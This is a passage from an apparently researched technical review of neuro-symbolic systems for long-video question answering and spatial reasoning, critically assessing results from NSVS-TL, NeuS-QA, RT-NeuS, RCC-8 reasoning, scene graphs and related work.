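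The real driving clips are too short to have provided 40-minute scenes by themselves, so somebody must have constructed the long videos. According to the *Temporal Logic Video (TLV) Dataset*, the collection that Choi and colleagues built for these experiments, the 45 Waymo videos for "A until B" have 8,736 frames in total, an average of 194 each. The 494 NuScenes videos average 40 frames. Even at one frame per second, a typical Waymo clip would last just over three minutes. The collection's other videos are made of still photographs. Unlike in real footage, an error in one unrelated photograph does little to predict an error in the next, which suits a method that treats frames as independent.

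GPT-4's decline may also have causes other than poor reasoning about time. The prompt contained a line of detected objects for each frame, and GPT-4 had to list the number of every frame that matched. If there was one line per second and each took about ten tokens, 1,000 seconds would take up 10,000 tokens, and the original version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 at once. The instructions were also imprecise. The example for "person until truck" included all frames with a person or a truck, provided that a truck appears, but left out the requirement that the person be present in every frame up to that point.

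Choi and colleagues also tested models that take the video itself as input, including Video-LLaMA, but left them out of the main comparison because these models could not return the exact frames that match a query.

### A test by another team

Khare and colleagues tested how well NSVS-TL could decide whether a short clip matched a query, using 7,468 clips from the same driving datasets and 15 types of query. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on matching clips and on non-matching clips, so guessing would score 50%. NSVS-TL scored 58%. LongVA-7B, a VLM that took the clips as input, scored 63%, and the team's own method, LogSTOP, scored 79% with YOLOv8.

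NSVS-TL did better on "A until B", with 70% against 61% for LongVA-7B. But it scored exactly 50% on six of the 15 query types, including "A and B until C", which suggests that it gave the same answer for nearly every clip of those types. Since it had reached an F1 score of 0.80 on "A and B until C" in its developers' tests on Waymo, the problem may be how the new team set it up or wrote the formulas. They also counted a match only when NSVS-TL returned the entire clip, although it is built to save a scene as soon as the formula is satisfied. Still, the result shows that a correct logical method can fail when another team uses it, so users need to test it on queries with known answers.

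LogSTOP's accuracy here also depended on the detector. It was 60% with OWLv2, 68% with Grounding DINO and 79% with YOLOv8. With OWLv2, LogSTOP did worse than LongVA-7B.

### Events that a single frame can't show

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that NSVS-TL can recognise a man on a horse but has trouble recognising a man falling from one. A single frame of the fall may look much like a man dismounting or lying beside a horse. A user could describe the fall as a sequence, such as "man on horse until man on ground", but that would also match a rider who gets off to sit on the grass. *RT-NeuS* and the system it builds on check each proposition over a window of several consecutive frames, which gives the detector some information about motion.

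The propositions also don't distinguish one car from another. "Car until pedestrian" can be satisfied even if a red car leaves the view as a blue one enters, because "car" stays true throughout. To find a particular car that waits for a pedestrian, the system would have to track that car from frame to frame. Khare and colleagues point out that their logic also can't directly express a count, such as "there are always two cars", so a detector would have to supply "two cars" as a single proposition.

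Queries that specify how much time passes between events also need a richer logic. Choi and colleagues open their paper with a query for scenes in which event C occurs "hours later" than event A. The operator "eventually" is not enough for this query, because it would accept C one frame after A. In their slides, they assign the query to metric temporal logic, which adds durations to the operators, but none of the patterns they tested includes a duration.

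### The cost of checking every frame

Perception takes most of the computing time. A system that uses a VLM as its detector has to call it for every proposition in every window of frames, so the number of calls is the number of windows times the number of propositions. *RT-NeuS* reports an average of 268 windows and 1,206 VLM calls per video for the question-answering system that Shah and colleagues built on this method. For videos of about an hour, that system took nearly 16 minutes per question, while the time spent on model checking stayed roughly constant as videos got longer.

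*RT-NeuS* cut the 16 minutes to 64 seconds. It uses a model that needs less compute to discard irrelevant and near-identical frames, then processes each remaining window once for all the propositions together. That is still about ten times slower than giving the video to a VLM directly. Small detectors trained for particular propositions would be faster, but they could detect only those.

A system can learn where to look in a long video instead of checking all of it. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) turns each query into a formal specification and uses it during training to reward the model according to the evidence the model gathers. According to the paper, all earlier neuro-symbolic video methods applied temporal logic only after perception.

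## Does checking the order of events first improve answers about long videos?

NeuS-QA, the question-answering system that Shah and colleagues built on NSVS-TL, uses logic to find the relevant part of a video and then shows a VLM only that part. On questions about what happened before or after another event, it raised the accuracy of four VLMs by 6 to 10 percentage points. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from checking the order of events, because methods that choose frames without any logic have produced gains of similar size. In a later test on more questions, NeuS-QA's gain was smaller, at 2 to 6 points.

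### From a question to a short clip

One of the paper's examples asks what topping a woman adds to a bowl after she pours hot water over granola and spoons in yogurt. NeuS-QA answers such a question in five steps:

1. A language model, o1-mini, turns the question into propositions ("woman pours hot water over granola" and so on) and a temporal-logic formula. It works from the question alone, without the answer options.
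2. A small VLM, InternVL2-8B, goes through the video in short windows at three frames per second. It answers yes or no for each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the detection score.
3. The system adds each window to a video automaton, and the model checker recalculates the probability that the formula holds. Once the probability passes a threshold, the system takes that stretch of video as its match.
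4. A VLM decides how far to extend the match in each direction, because the answer to an "after" question often lies just past the events that the question names.
5. Another VLM, such as GPT-4o, answers the question from 32 frames of the resulting clip.

The median clip lasts 40 seconds, so its 32 frames are 1.25 seconds apart, compared with nearly two minutes if they were spread over an hour.

The formulas in the papers don't always match the questions. For the granola question, Shah and colleagues print:

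(PoursWater ∧ SpoonsYogurt) ∧ ◇PlacesTopping

As written, this requires the woman to pour the water and spoon the yogurt in the same window, but the paper's diagram shows the three events in frames 1, 21 and 43. The formula ◇(PoursWater ∧ ◇(SpoonsYogurt ∧ ◇PlacesTopping)) allows gaps between them.

In *LE-NeuS*, Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) present a faster version of the system, which they later renamed RT-NeuS. Their example asks what a man uses tree branches for after he goes into a forest, finds the branches and strips off the bark. The formula joins the first three events with "and" and requires them to hold until he uses the branches. Under the standard definition of "until", any moment when he is using branches satisfies this formula, whatever happened earlier. The system could therefore find the right scene without checking the order of events.

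Another weakness, Shah and colleagues warn, is that a single missed detection can make the system reject the right segment. If a question names four events and the detector independently finds each of them 90% of the time, it finds all four only 66% of the time. The team calibrated the detector on 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions, using randomly mismatched captions as negative examples. Random captions are usually easy to reject, unlike the near-misses in a video, such as a woman who picks up a spoon but doesn't touch the yogurt.

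### How large is the gain?

For the main test, Shah and colleagues chose four of LongVideoBench's 17 question categories. These four ask about something before or after an event, an object or a piece of text. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 228 questions, out of the benchmark's 6,678.

| Model that answers | Whole video (%) | NeuS-QA clip (%) | Net gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
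| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.44 | 60.09 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 49.56 | 58.33 | 20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.07 | 58.77 | 13 |
| Aria | 53.07 | 58.77 | 13 |

Shah and colleagues claim an improvement of "over 10%" in the abstract of the version they published in March 2026. This is true of the relative increase, which ranges from 11% to 19% across the four models, but the largest gain in the table is 9.7 percentage points.

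The paper reports that NeuS-QA changed 42 of GPT-4o's answers from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, a net gain of 20 questions, or 8.8 percentage points. (A caption gives 9.77 points, apparently a misprint for 8.77.) The 95% confidence interval, calculated for this reference, runs from about 2 to 16 points. NeuS-QA therefore probably helps GPT-4o on such questions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

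Discarding the rest of the video is risky, as the 22 spoiled answers show. Shah and colleagues also tried keeping the whole video and sampling the chosen part more densely. The better of two such methods corrected only 28 answers and spoiled 19, giving GPT-4o a score of 53.5%. Giving the VLMs 48 frames of the clip instead of 32 slightly raised three models' scores but lowered GPT-4o's from 58.3% to 56.1%.

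NeuS-QA improved accuracy less on CinePile, a set of questions about film scenes. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 50.73% to 53.66%, which fits six more correct answers out of 205. If Qwen2.5-VL's answers changed as often as GPT-4o's did on LongVideoBench, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −4 to +10 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports that NeuS-QA beat several other systems that search videos, but those systems don't seem to have answered the same questions. Their percentages are consistent with tests of about 52 questions for VideoAgent, 136 for LVNet and 179 for T*. Liang and colleagues reuse these percentages in a test with a different number of questions, so both comparisons are weak evidence of which system is better.

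Liang and colleagues also retested NeuS-QA, apparently on 307 questions from the same four categories. This time it improved Qwen2.5-VL by 5.9 points, LLaVA-Video by 4.2, VideoLLaMA3 by 3.9 and InternVL2.5 by 2.3. Four of NeuS-QA's developers worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication, and no outside group appears to have published one.

### Does the logic cause the gain?

To measure the effect of the logic, Shah and colleagues removed the formula and the automaton and asked a VLM directly whether each segment was relevant to the question. Accuracy fell from 58.33% to 40.09%, which they take as evidence that the symbolic part is essential.

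But GPT-4o scored 49.56% with no selection, so this way of choosing segments was worse than spreading the frames evenly. Beating it doesn't show that logic is better than a competent selector. The simplified version also drops the separate propositions, which may be useful in themselves because it is probably easier for a VLM to judge whether a woman is pouring water than whether a segment is relevant to a long question. A better test would keep the propositions and their scores and choose the stretch of video where the scores are highest, regardless of order. Any advantage NeuS-QA kept over that version would come from the order check.

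Gains in the other categories of question also suggest that checking the order of events isn't the whole explanation. If it were the main benefit, the gains should be concentrated in the four categories about before and after. LLaVA-OneVision improved by an average of 6.0 points in those four and 5.2 in the other thirteen. Qwen2.5-VL improved by an average of 10 to 12 points in the four (the paper gives two baseline scores for one of them) and 8 in the rest. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that when a question has no temporal structure, their system treats it as a single proposition and looks for the most relevant clip. A good search for relevant clips might therefore provide much of the benefit on its own.

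Accuracy here also depends on the detector. Using Qwen2.5-VL instead of InternVL2-8B to detect the propositions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with NeuS-QA from 58.33% to 52.63%. That removed about two-thirds of the gain, even though the logic was the same.

Shah and colleagues also gave a VLM the segments that human annotators had marked as relevant. It scored 52%, compared with 59% on the segments that NeuS-QA chose. They suggest that NeuS-QA's segments worked better because those segments include events just before and after the marked moment. That seems plausible, but then part of the gain would come from using longer segments. Extending the human segments by similar amounts would show how much of the difference remains.

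### Does it help more on longer videos?

The paper presents NeuS-QA as a remedy for long videos, so its advantage should grow with length. The only table that splits the results by length compares it with the version without logic:

| Length of video | NeuS-QA (%) | Without logic (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | 61.33 | 42.67 | 18.7 |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 56.86 | 38.82 | 18.0 |

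The advantage is about 18 points in both rows, so this table doesn't show it growing with video length. NeuS-QA scored 4.5 points lower on the longer videos than on the shorter ones, and the version without logic scored 3.9 points lower. The scores are consistent with 75 questions about shorter videos and 153 about longer ones, too few to measure a change of this size. The 95% interval for the change in NeuS-QA's score runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 9.

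The paper claims that NeuS-QA's performance "remains stable or improves" as videos get longer, while prompting-based methods decline substantially, and it cites a chart as evidence. But according to its caption, the chart shows NeuS-QA's gain over a VLM given human-annotated segments, not over one given the whole video. A VLM given an annotated segment doesn't have to search, however long the video is, so the chart can't show how video length affects searching or direct prompting. To support the claim, the paper would need to report the accuracy of direct prompting at each video length.

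### How RT-NeuS cuts the cost

Liang and colleagues say NeuS-QA is up to 90 times slower than direct prompting, mainly because its detector checks every proposition in every window. The average times they report suggest a larger gap, with NeuS-QA taking 554 seconds per question and a VLM with 32 frames taking about 4, a ratio of 133.

RT-NeuS cut the average to 171 seconds by checking all of a window's propositions together. It saves more time by checking fewer windows. CLIP, a small network trained to match pictures with captions, turns each frame and each proposition into a list of 512 numbers. RT-NeuS compares the lists and keeps frames whose similarity to at least one proposition is above 0.21, along with some of the video around them. It then goes through these frames in order and drops any whose similarity to the last one it kept is 0.9 or more. The VLM checks only the remaining frames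 and their close neighbours. Every other frame gets the same labels as the last kept frame before it.

This reduced the average number of windows from 268 to 56 and the time to 45 seconds. It saves the most time on long videos, because a larger share of their content is irrelevant. The first filter kept 96% of the frames in the 15-second group but only 26% of those in the longest group, where RT-NeuS was more than 13 times as fast as NeuS-QA. CLIP still has to process all the sampled frames, so the amount of computation still grows with the length of the video.

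The second filter could remove a brief event that barely changes the picture, such as a hand slipping a key into a pocket. Overall, the two changes lowered accuracy only from 62.0% to 60.2%. That loss may be acceptable for a system that is 12 times as fast, but InternVL2.5 alone scored 59.6% on these questions, so the advantage of using logic shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6.

A further change in RT-NeuS, sending separate segments around the events in a question, raised accuracy to 67.1% and takes almost no extra time. NeuS-QA cuts out one continuous clip, even when the events are far apart. If one occurs at minute 5 and the other at minute 45, the clip lasts 40 minutes and its 32 frames are 75 seconds apart. If RT-NeuS sends two 20-second segments, the same 32 frames are 1.25 seconds apart. With InternVL2.5, this change added about three times as many points as NeuS-QA had originally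 gained over the plain VLM. Much of the benefit of these systems may therefore come from how they distribute the frames.

### Choosing frames without logic

*FOCUS* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improves the choice of frames without using formulas. It divides a video into short clips and uses a small network to score how well a few frames from each clip match the question. It then samples more frames from clips whose scores are high or still uncertain, and picks its final frames from the best clips. *FOCUS* scores less than 2% of the frames, while NeuS-QA runs a much larger detector on three frames per second, which is 10% of a video recorded at 30 frames per second.

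The closest comparison is on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which both teams tested on LongVideoBench with 32 frames. FOCUS raised its accuracy by 5.9 points, from 54.8% to 60.7%. NeuS-QA raised it by 5.7 points on the before-and-after questions and by an average of 5.4 across all 17 categories. The tests differed because only Shah and colleagues added subtitles to the frames. With GPT-4o, FOCUS added 3.2 points on LongVideoBench, while NeuS-QA added 8.8 on its smaller set of questions.

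Zhu and colleagues also report that FOCUS improves accuracy by 11.9% on LongVideoBench videos longer than 20 minutes, well above its gains on the benchmark as a whole. A simple relevance search can therefore produce an advantage that grows with video length, so such an advantage would not by itself be evidence that logic helps.

Logic may be more useful when the evidence is spread over several scenes. *KFS-Bench* (2025) tested four frame-selection methods that don't use logic, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 32 frames. The best result on LongVideoBench questions that depend on one scene was 67.7%, up from 59.5%, but on questions that depend on more than one scene it was 54.2%, up from 51.2%. A selector that ranks frames by similarity to the question may take nearly all of them from the most obvious scene and miss the others. A formula with a proposition for each event makes the system look for every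 event, although a checklist that doesn't specify their order could do the same.

Better frame selection still helps when models receive more frames. With 128 frames, the selection method in *MarKey* (2026) beat even spacing by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Reason First, Retrieve What Matters* (2026) describes a method that has the model attempt an answer first, then looks for frames that would help it decide between the remaining possibilities. This raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on LongVideoBench from 56.3% to 60.4%. Both methods are better baselines for NeuS-QA than the segment selector in its own ablation, but nobody seems to have compared them with NeuS-QA on the same questions.

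### Tests with newer models

The strongest model that Shah and colleagues tested with NeuS-QA is GPT-4o, from 2024. A model that can process an hour of video at one frame per second should gain less from a system that finds the right 40-second segment, because it already receives frames from that segment. It might still benefit from having less irrelevant video to process.

Members of the same group have tested a newer model with a search method that uses no logic when it answers. In *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering*, GPT-5.2 scored 57.8% on LongVideoBench with 64 evenly spaced frames and 54.4% when it searched for clips itself. It also did worse with search on Video-MME and MLVU, but slightly better on LVBench, where the videos are longest. The search used only about 25 frames per question on LongVideoBench, and the researchers observed that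 GPT-5.2 often answered before it had all the information. A strong model doesn't automatically search well, so a formula that lists the required evidence might help it, although this experiment didn't test that.

Better evidence comes from TimeLogicQA, a test with 3,000 questions about whether events happen before, during or until others. Many of its clips are short, so it tests reasoning about order more than handling of long recordings. In *Temporal Evidence Routing with Structured Visual Evidence for TimeLogicQA*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro list when each event happened and used fixed rules to work out the answer. This system scored 81.8%, compared with 62.5% when Gemini answered directly.

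A 19-point gain on 3,000 questions is far too large to be chance, but the system differed from the baseline in several other ways. It showed Gemini every frame of the shortest clips, searched longer videos for relevant windows, checked each answer option separately, and replaced the original answer only when several checks agreed. Because Sun and colleagues changed all of these things together, their comparison can't show how much the rules contributed, although they say it isolates the value of explicit temporal reasoning.

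*TLG* (Alavi, 2026) used the same test and separated some of these effects. Its system first looked up when each action occurs in the human annotations of the source videos, then applied logical rules to those times. With a VLM answering the questions that the annotations didn't cover, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 67.4%. However, the benchmark's makers had generated the questions from the same annotations, so looking up the times was close to looking up the answers. The result shows what rules can do when perception is nearly perfect, but new footage doesn't come with such annotations.

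For the remaining questions, about 43% of the test, Alavi compared several ways of using a model instead of annotations. The overall scores were:

| Method for the questions without annotations | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VLM answers directly | 67.37 |
| VLM lists the times of events, logic answers | 67.10 |
| VLM lists the times of events, language model answers | 56.63 |

Logic did 10.5 points better than a language model at reasoning over a list of events. That gap is about 314 questions, or nearly a quarter of those without annotations. But logic did no better than asking the VLM directly, apparently because the VLM made too many mistakes about when events happened. These results support using logic once perception and reasoning are separate, but they don't show that separating them improves the answer.

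The models' perception may explain why Alavi's result differs from that of Sun and colleagues. Alavi's VLM was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older and smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rules are more useful when the event times they use are correct. Running the same rules on event times from both models, with everything else unchanged, would test this explanation.

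## How can symbols represent large spaces and moving objects?

Symbols can describe a large space as a set of regions and the relations between them, such as "inside" or "touching". A system can then check whether a new detection is consistent with the regions and relations already recorded. It can also group small regions into larger ones, so that it doesn't have to search every small region to answer a query. In tests on satellite images and robot maps, adding such knowledge raised a neural network's accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points. These tests compared the network only with a similar one that lacked this knowledge, not with a large VLM.

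### Eight relations between regions

Temporal logic has the operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Its closest spatial counterpart is the region connection calculus (RCC-8), a set of eight relations, exactly one of which holds between any two regions. *Efficient Methods for Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* (Renz and Nebel, 2011) defines all eight from a single basic relation, which holds when two regions share a point.

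| Relation | Meaning | Example (a and b) |
|---|---|---|
| DC, disconnected | They share no point | A school and a lake across town |
| EC, externally connected | They touch but don't overlap | School grounds and the road beside them |
| PO, partial overlap | Each is partly inside the other | A flood and a field |
| EQ, equal | They are the same region | A park and a nature reserve with the same border |
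| TPP, tangential proper part | a is inside b and touches its edge | A gatehouse and the school grounds |
| NTPP, non-tangential proper part | a is inside b, away from its edge | A playground and the school grounds around it |
| TPP⁻¹ | The reverse of TPP | The school grounds and the gatehouse |
| NTPP⁻¹ | The reverse of NTPP | The school grounds and the playground |

If a system doesn't know which of the eight relations holds, it can keep a list of the possible ones. There are 2⁸ = 256 such lists, including the empty list. An empty list means that the facts contradict each other.

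Knowing how one region relates to a second, and the second to a third, can limit how the first relates to the third. The playground is inside the school grounds and away from their edge, and the grounds only touch the road, so the playground and the road must be disconnected. The gatehouse is inside the grounds at their edge, so it could either touch the road or be disconnected from it. But if the school is disconnected from the lake, and the lake from a farm, any of the eight relations could hold between the school and the farm.

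Checking spatial relations against each other can expose a false detection. Suppose an official map shows the playground inside the grounds and the road beside them. A network then mistakes the dark running track in an aerial photograph of the playground for part of the road, and reports that the road and the playground overlap. According to the map, the road and the playground must be disconnected, so at least one of the three relations is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, because somebody may have built a road across the grounds since the map came out.

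The check works here because the facts come from two sources. If a program traces all three regions in the same photograph and measures their relations correctly, the results can't contradict each other, even if the labels are wrong, because the traced shapes do have those relations. To catch a mistake within one image, the system also needs rules about kinds of object, such as "roads don't cross playgrounds".

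### Uncertain boundaries

The relations are sensitive to small tracing errors. A one-pixel error in the edge of the school grounds changes "touching" to "overlapping" if the edge is too far out, or to "disconnected" if it is too far in. The logic can therefore add brittleness of its own. One remedy is a looser relation that covers both touching and overlapping, but it allows fewer conclusions.

Some regions, such as forests, have no exact edge. *Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* (Lee, Sioutis and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving each possible spatial relation a probability. In its example, a blurred image leaves a 45% probability that a yolk is contained in an egg and a 55% probability that they only overlap. The system can then use the knowledge that yolks are inside eggs to favour containment.

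In the school example, suppose the system is 90% confident that the playground is inside the grounds, 80% confident that the grounds only touch the road, and 60% confident that the playground and the road overlap. Assume that if either of the first two relations is wrong, that pair of regions overlaps instead, and that if the third is wrong, the playground and the road are disconnected. Choosing the most likely relation for each pair gives the impossible combination, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 if the errors are independent. Removing that combination and rescaling the probabilities of the others to add up to one lowers the probability that the playground and the road overlap from 60% to about 30%. Lee and colleagues describe a system of this general kind as a goal but don't test one.

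### Viewpoint and movement

Relations in a picture can differ from those on the ground. Gilpin and Ilievski, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, give the example of a monitoring system that detects a vehicle overlapping a bike lane but can't conclude that this is a traffic violation. A rule could supply the missing step:

□¬PO(Vehicle, BikeLane)

This means that a vehicle must never partly overlap the bike lane. But a van parked next to the lane may hide part of it from a low camera, so the two overlap in the picture but not on the road. The system has to convert the picture into positions on the ground before it applies the rule. The rule also needs exceptions, such as for a driver who crosses the lane to turn. Gilpin and Ilievski list brittle rules as one limitation of neuro-symbolic systems. Their position paper classifies traffic tasks and argues for this approach, so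 it isn't evidence that the approach beats a neural baseline.

Directional terms depend on viewpoint. "In front of the car" may mean ahead of its bonnet or between the car and the observer. Some spatial calculi deal with this by giving each object a heading and dividing the space around it into sectors, but a detector must then determine which way each object faces.

Neural networks can also learn such relations. Lee and colleagues trained two networks to answer whether one object is in front of another from the other's point of view. Neither network could learn this from those questions alone. When the training also included simpler tasks, such as finding an object and telling which way it faces, they reached about 100% on the training questions and improved on new ones. The researchers designed the training data around the steps they knew were necessary, but the networks needed no logical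 rules to answer.

As an object moves, its spatial relations can change only in certain orders. A car that is clear of a bike lane has to touch it before overlapping it, so a system can look for impossible jumps in a sequence of detections. But the car may pass through several relations between frames. At 10 metres per second and three frames per second, it moves 3.3 metres between frames, enough to go from clear of a narrow lane to partly across it. With one frame every ten seconds, it moves 100 metres, and almost any change is possible. The check therefore needs closely spaced frames, which take a lot of computation to process in a long recording. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Tractable Fragments of Temporal Sequences of Topological Information*, studies which restrictions on the relations keep such reasoning manageable over a sequence of moments.

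### How the cost of checking grows

To look for contradictions among many regions, a program goes through them three at a time and applies this update:

R(i, j) ← R(i, j) ∩ (R(i, k) ∘ R(k, j))

R(i, j) is the list of possible relations between regions i and j. For any three regions, the symbol ∘ combines the lists for two pairs into a list of the relations they allow for the third pair, and ∩ keeps only the relations that appear in both lists it joins. The program repeats these steps until no list changes. If a list becomes empty, the facts contradict each other.

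The time this takes can grow with the cube of the number of regions. A set of 500 regions contains about 21 million groups of three, and a set of 5,000 contains about 21 billion, so ten times as many regions means about 1,000 times as much work.

This procedure finds any contradiction if the relation between every pair is known, but it can miss contradictions if some lists contain several possibilities. The full check is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On Redundant Topological Constraints* (2014) notes that the same is true of a widely used calculus for time intervals.

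The check is often feasible in practice. Renz and Nebel generated 132,000 random problems with 110 to 500 regions, and their methods solved all but seven within a fixed limit on the search. In the hardest range, 99% of the 500-region problems took at most about 90 seconds on a workstation with 1 GB of memory. But when they used only the relations that are hardest to reason about, many problems with 80 regions were too difficult. A real map should be easier in one way, because a program can measure most of the relations directly, but a city has far more than 500 buildings.

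### Correcting maps of two Swedish cities

A system can avoid most of this computation by comparing only neighbouring regions. *Semantic Referee* (2019) describes a system that does this with satellite images of Stockholm and Boden. A neural network first labels each pixel as building, road, railway, vegetation or water. A program then groups the pixels into regions and treats any region with a certainty below 70% as a likely mistake. For each such region, it computes the RCC-8 relations to nearby regions and looks for a pattern.

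In Stockholm, the most common pattern, with 136 cases, was a doubtful region that touched a building. The system looked this pattern up in an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate, and found "shadow". The network had been labelling dark patches beside buildings as water or railway. The reasoner then estimated where the shadows were, how high the ground and buildings were, and which doubtful regions broke a rule. The network trained again with these estimates as three extra inputs, and the cycle repeated until its accuracy stopped improving.

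When tested on both cities, the network trained on Stockholm improved in accuracy from 81.4% to 86.7%, and the one trained on Boden improved from 73.2% to 81.3%. On a separate set of aerial images, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.3%. The baseline was the same network before it received any feedback, so these results show that the extra information helped this network, but they don't show that the system would beat a stronger one. Measured heights worked slightly better than the reasoner's estimates, with a mean accuracy of 82.8% against 80.6%, so it makes sense to give the network a height map directly if one is available.

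The program divides each 4,000 by 4,000 pixel image into about 30,000 segments, averaging some 530 pixels each, and compares regions only within the same segment. If the segments stay the same size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the area, not with its cube. However, the system can't detect contradictions between distant regions, such as a river that flows into one side of a district and never comes out.

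The rules may also be wrong for a new region. Both networks were less accurate in the city they hadn't trained on, and the reasoner improved the results there too. But the developers had added seven rules they knew were valid for both cities, including one that buildings don't directly touch water. In Venice, that rule would mark correct labels as suspect. Even in Stockholm, as Lee and colleagues point out, a dark area beside a tall building could be water, but the system would always label it shadow. The system treats its rules as correct and can't revise them.

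### Layers from objects to districts

A scene graph represents objects and places as nodes and the relations between them as links. Arranging the nodes in layers can make a large area easier to search. *Integrating Neuro-Symbolic Approaches in Autonomous Systems* (Speranzon, Lockheed Martin, 2025) describes five layers, from lowest to highest: a labelled 3D surface, objects and moving agents, places (patches of free space that a robot can move through), rooms, and buildings. Outdoors, the upper layers could be streets and districts.

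Suppose a program stores a town as 20 buildings, each with 50 rooms, and each room has 40 objects, for a total of 40,000 objects. To check whether there is a fire extinguisher in the town hall kitchen, the program can look for the town hall among the 20 buildings, the kitchen among its 50 rooms and the extinguisher among the kitchen's 40 objects. That takes at most 110 checks. If the town grows to 200 buildings and 400,000 objects, the search takes at most 290 checks.

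Some queries benefit much less. To count every fire extinguisher in town, the program would have to check every room, unless somebody had stored the totals in advance. The detector must also process the whole area once to build the graph, although later queries can reuse the result. NeuS-QA runs its detector again for each new question. The biggest risk is a wrong label in an upper layer. If the graph lists the kitchen as an office, a search for the extinguisher in the kitchen will skip that room.

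### How accurate are the upper layers?

In *Indoor and Outdoor 3D Scene Graph Generation via Language-Enabled Spatial Ontologies*, Strader, Hughes and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network can label these larger areas when it has few training examples. Outdoor spaces have no obvious hierarchy like rooms and buildings, and hardly any labelled datasets exist for them, so the team had a language model write the ontology. For each type of area, they asked it which items from a fixed list best distinguish that type from the others. For example, a shower distinguishes a bathroom from a bedroom better than a wall does.

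During training, a rule rewarded the network for choosing labels that agreed with the ontology, given the nearby objects and surfaces. The researchers tested the network on 90 indoor scenes and two outdoor sites, the grounds of West Point in New York and the area around a Boston beach. Each outdoor route was roughly 0.5 to 1 kilometre long, so these "large" spaces are much smaller than a city.

With only 0.1% of the training labels, the ontology raised accuracy from 12.3% to 25.1% indoors and from an average of 29.0% to 37.2% outdoors. With all the indoor labels, the network did about equally well with and without it, so the ontology seems to make up for missing labels. It was more useful for room types that had no labels in training. When the team removed the labels for six room types, including kitchens and bedrooms, accuracy was 32.5% with the ontology and 24.7% without it.

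The baseline was a graph neural network, which passes information between linked nodes, trained on the same data. This comparison is a fair test of what the ontology adds, but it says less about the whole system because it didn't include a large VLM that labels each area from images. In the outdoor tests, the training and test places came from the same routes, so the results don't show how well the network would work in a new region.

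Accuracy depended heavily on how many items the language model listed for each type of area. The table shows the results when the network learned from the ontology alone, with no labels.

| Ontology | Indoor (%) | West Point (%) | Boston beach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best list length | 23.1 | 42.7 | 28.7 |
| Language model, worst list length | 2.7 | 11.9 | 16.1 |
| Written by hand | 27.7 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

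At its best, the language model's ontology beat the handwritten one outdoors but not indoors. The team chose the list length that gave the highest accuracy on the test data, which makes the main results look somewhat better than they should. A user without labelled data for a place couldn't choose the length this way, though the team suggests checking the lists against a small ontology based on human judgement.

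Some errors came from the ontology. The network labelled a lounge as a bedroom because the room contained a day-bed, which the dataset lists simply as a bed. On the beach, few objects distinguish one type of area from another, and the ontology made no significant difference.

The experiments measured labelling accuracy and speed, but did not measure how much of the data a query could skip. With accuracy at 25% to 37%, a program that used these labels to decide where to look would often skip the right place. The logic is also used only during training, so the finished network can still produce labels that break the rules. Speranzon, who worked on the project, suggests also using the rules to monitor the network's output, but lists how to do this as an open question.

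### Drones at a wildfire

Wildfires cover large areas and involve moving objects and changing boundaries. In *Challenge Problems in Developing a Neuro-Symbolic OODA Loop*, Speranzon, Debrunner and colleagues propose them as a test problem for neuro-symbolic systems but don't test a system. Firefighting manuals contain useful rules, such as never attacking an aggressive fire at its head. To follow that rule, a system has to work out where the head is while smoke hides the fire front and wind moves it.

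Turning continuous measurements into symbols always loses some information, and two sensors may produce symbols that contradict each other. Speranzon and colleagues also warn that researchers often test neuro-symbolic methods on large datasets but with small, hand-built sets of rules that are much simpler than a real application needs. Researchers also have no established way to measure how much training data a given set of rules can save.

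In his later talk, Speranzon works through an example of a rescue by two drones. The system describes each drone with 11 true-or-false facts, such as whether it is inside the search area and whether it has enough fuel. Each action is allowed only when certain facts are true, so a drone can start searching only if it is inside the area and has enough fuel. When a drone first spots a group of people, it can detect only their direction. The second drone helps narrow down their position, and once the system marks the group as located, one of the drones can drop a medical kit. The threshold for "located" therefore matters in the same way as the cut-offs in NSVS-TL. The example illustrates the method but includes no measured comparison with a neural system.

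Speranzon argues for using symbols here because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. With the four actions in his example, two drones have 16 combinations and ten drones have about a million. Symbols don't remove this growth, but the conditions can rule out many of the combinations. At the start of the rescue, for example, each drone can only enter the search area.

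## Can logical rules help train the perception?

Logical rules can help train a detector, mainly when labels are scarce. A network can learn to recognise unlabelled symbols because a rule can turn an error in the final answer into a correction for each symbol. In one small navigation task, a system that had the rule scored 0.98 after 30 training examples, while a network without it scored 0.66. By 100 examples, their scores were level. With this method, however, the network can learn the wrong symbols and still get every training answer right.

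Video systems such as NSVS-TL and NeuS-QA reason over the output of an already trained detector. Training through logic also uses the rule to adjust the detector itself.

### Learning digits from their sum

The standard example uses pairs of handwritten digits. Each pair has a label for the sum and none for the digits, so the only label on a 3 beside a 2 is "5". A neural network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A program then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the label:

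P(sum = s) = Σ P₁(i) × P₂(j), over all i and j with i + j = s

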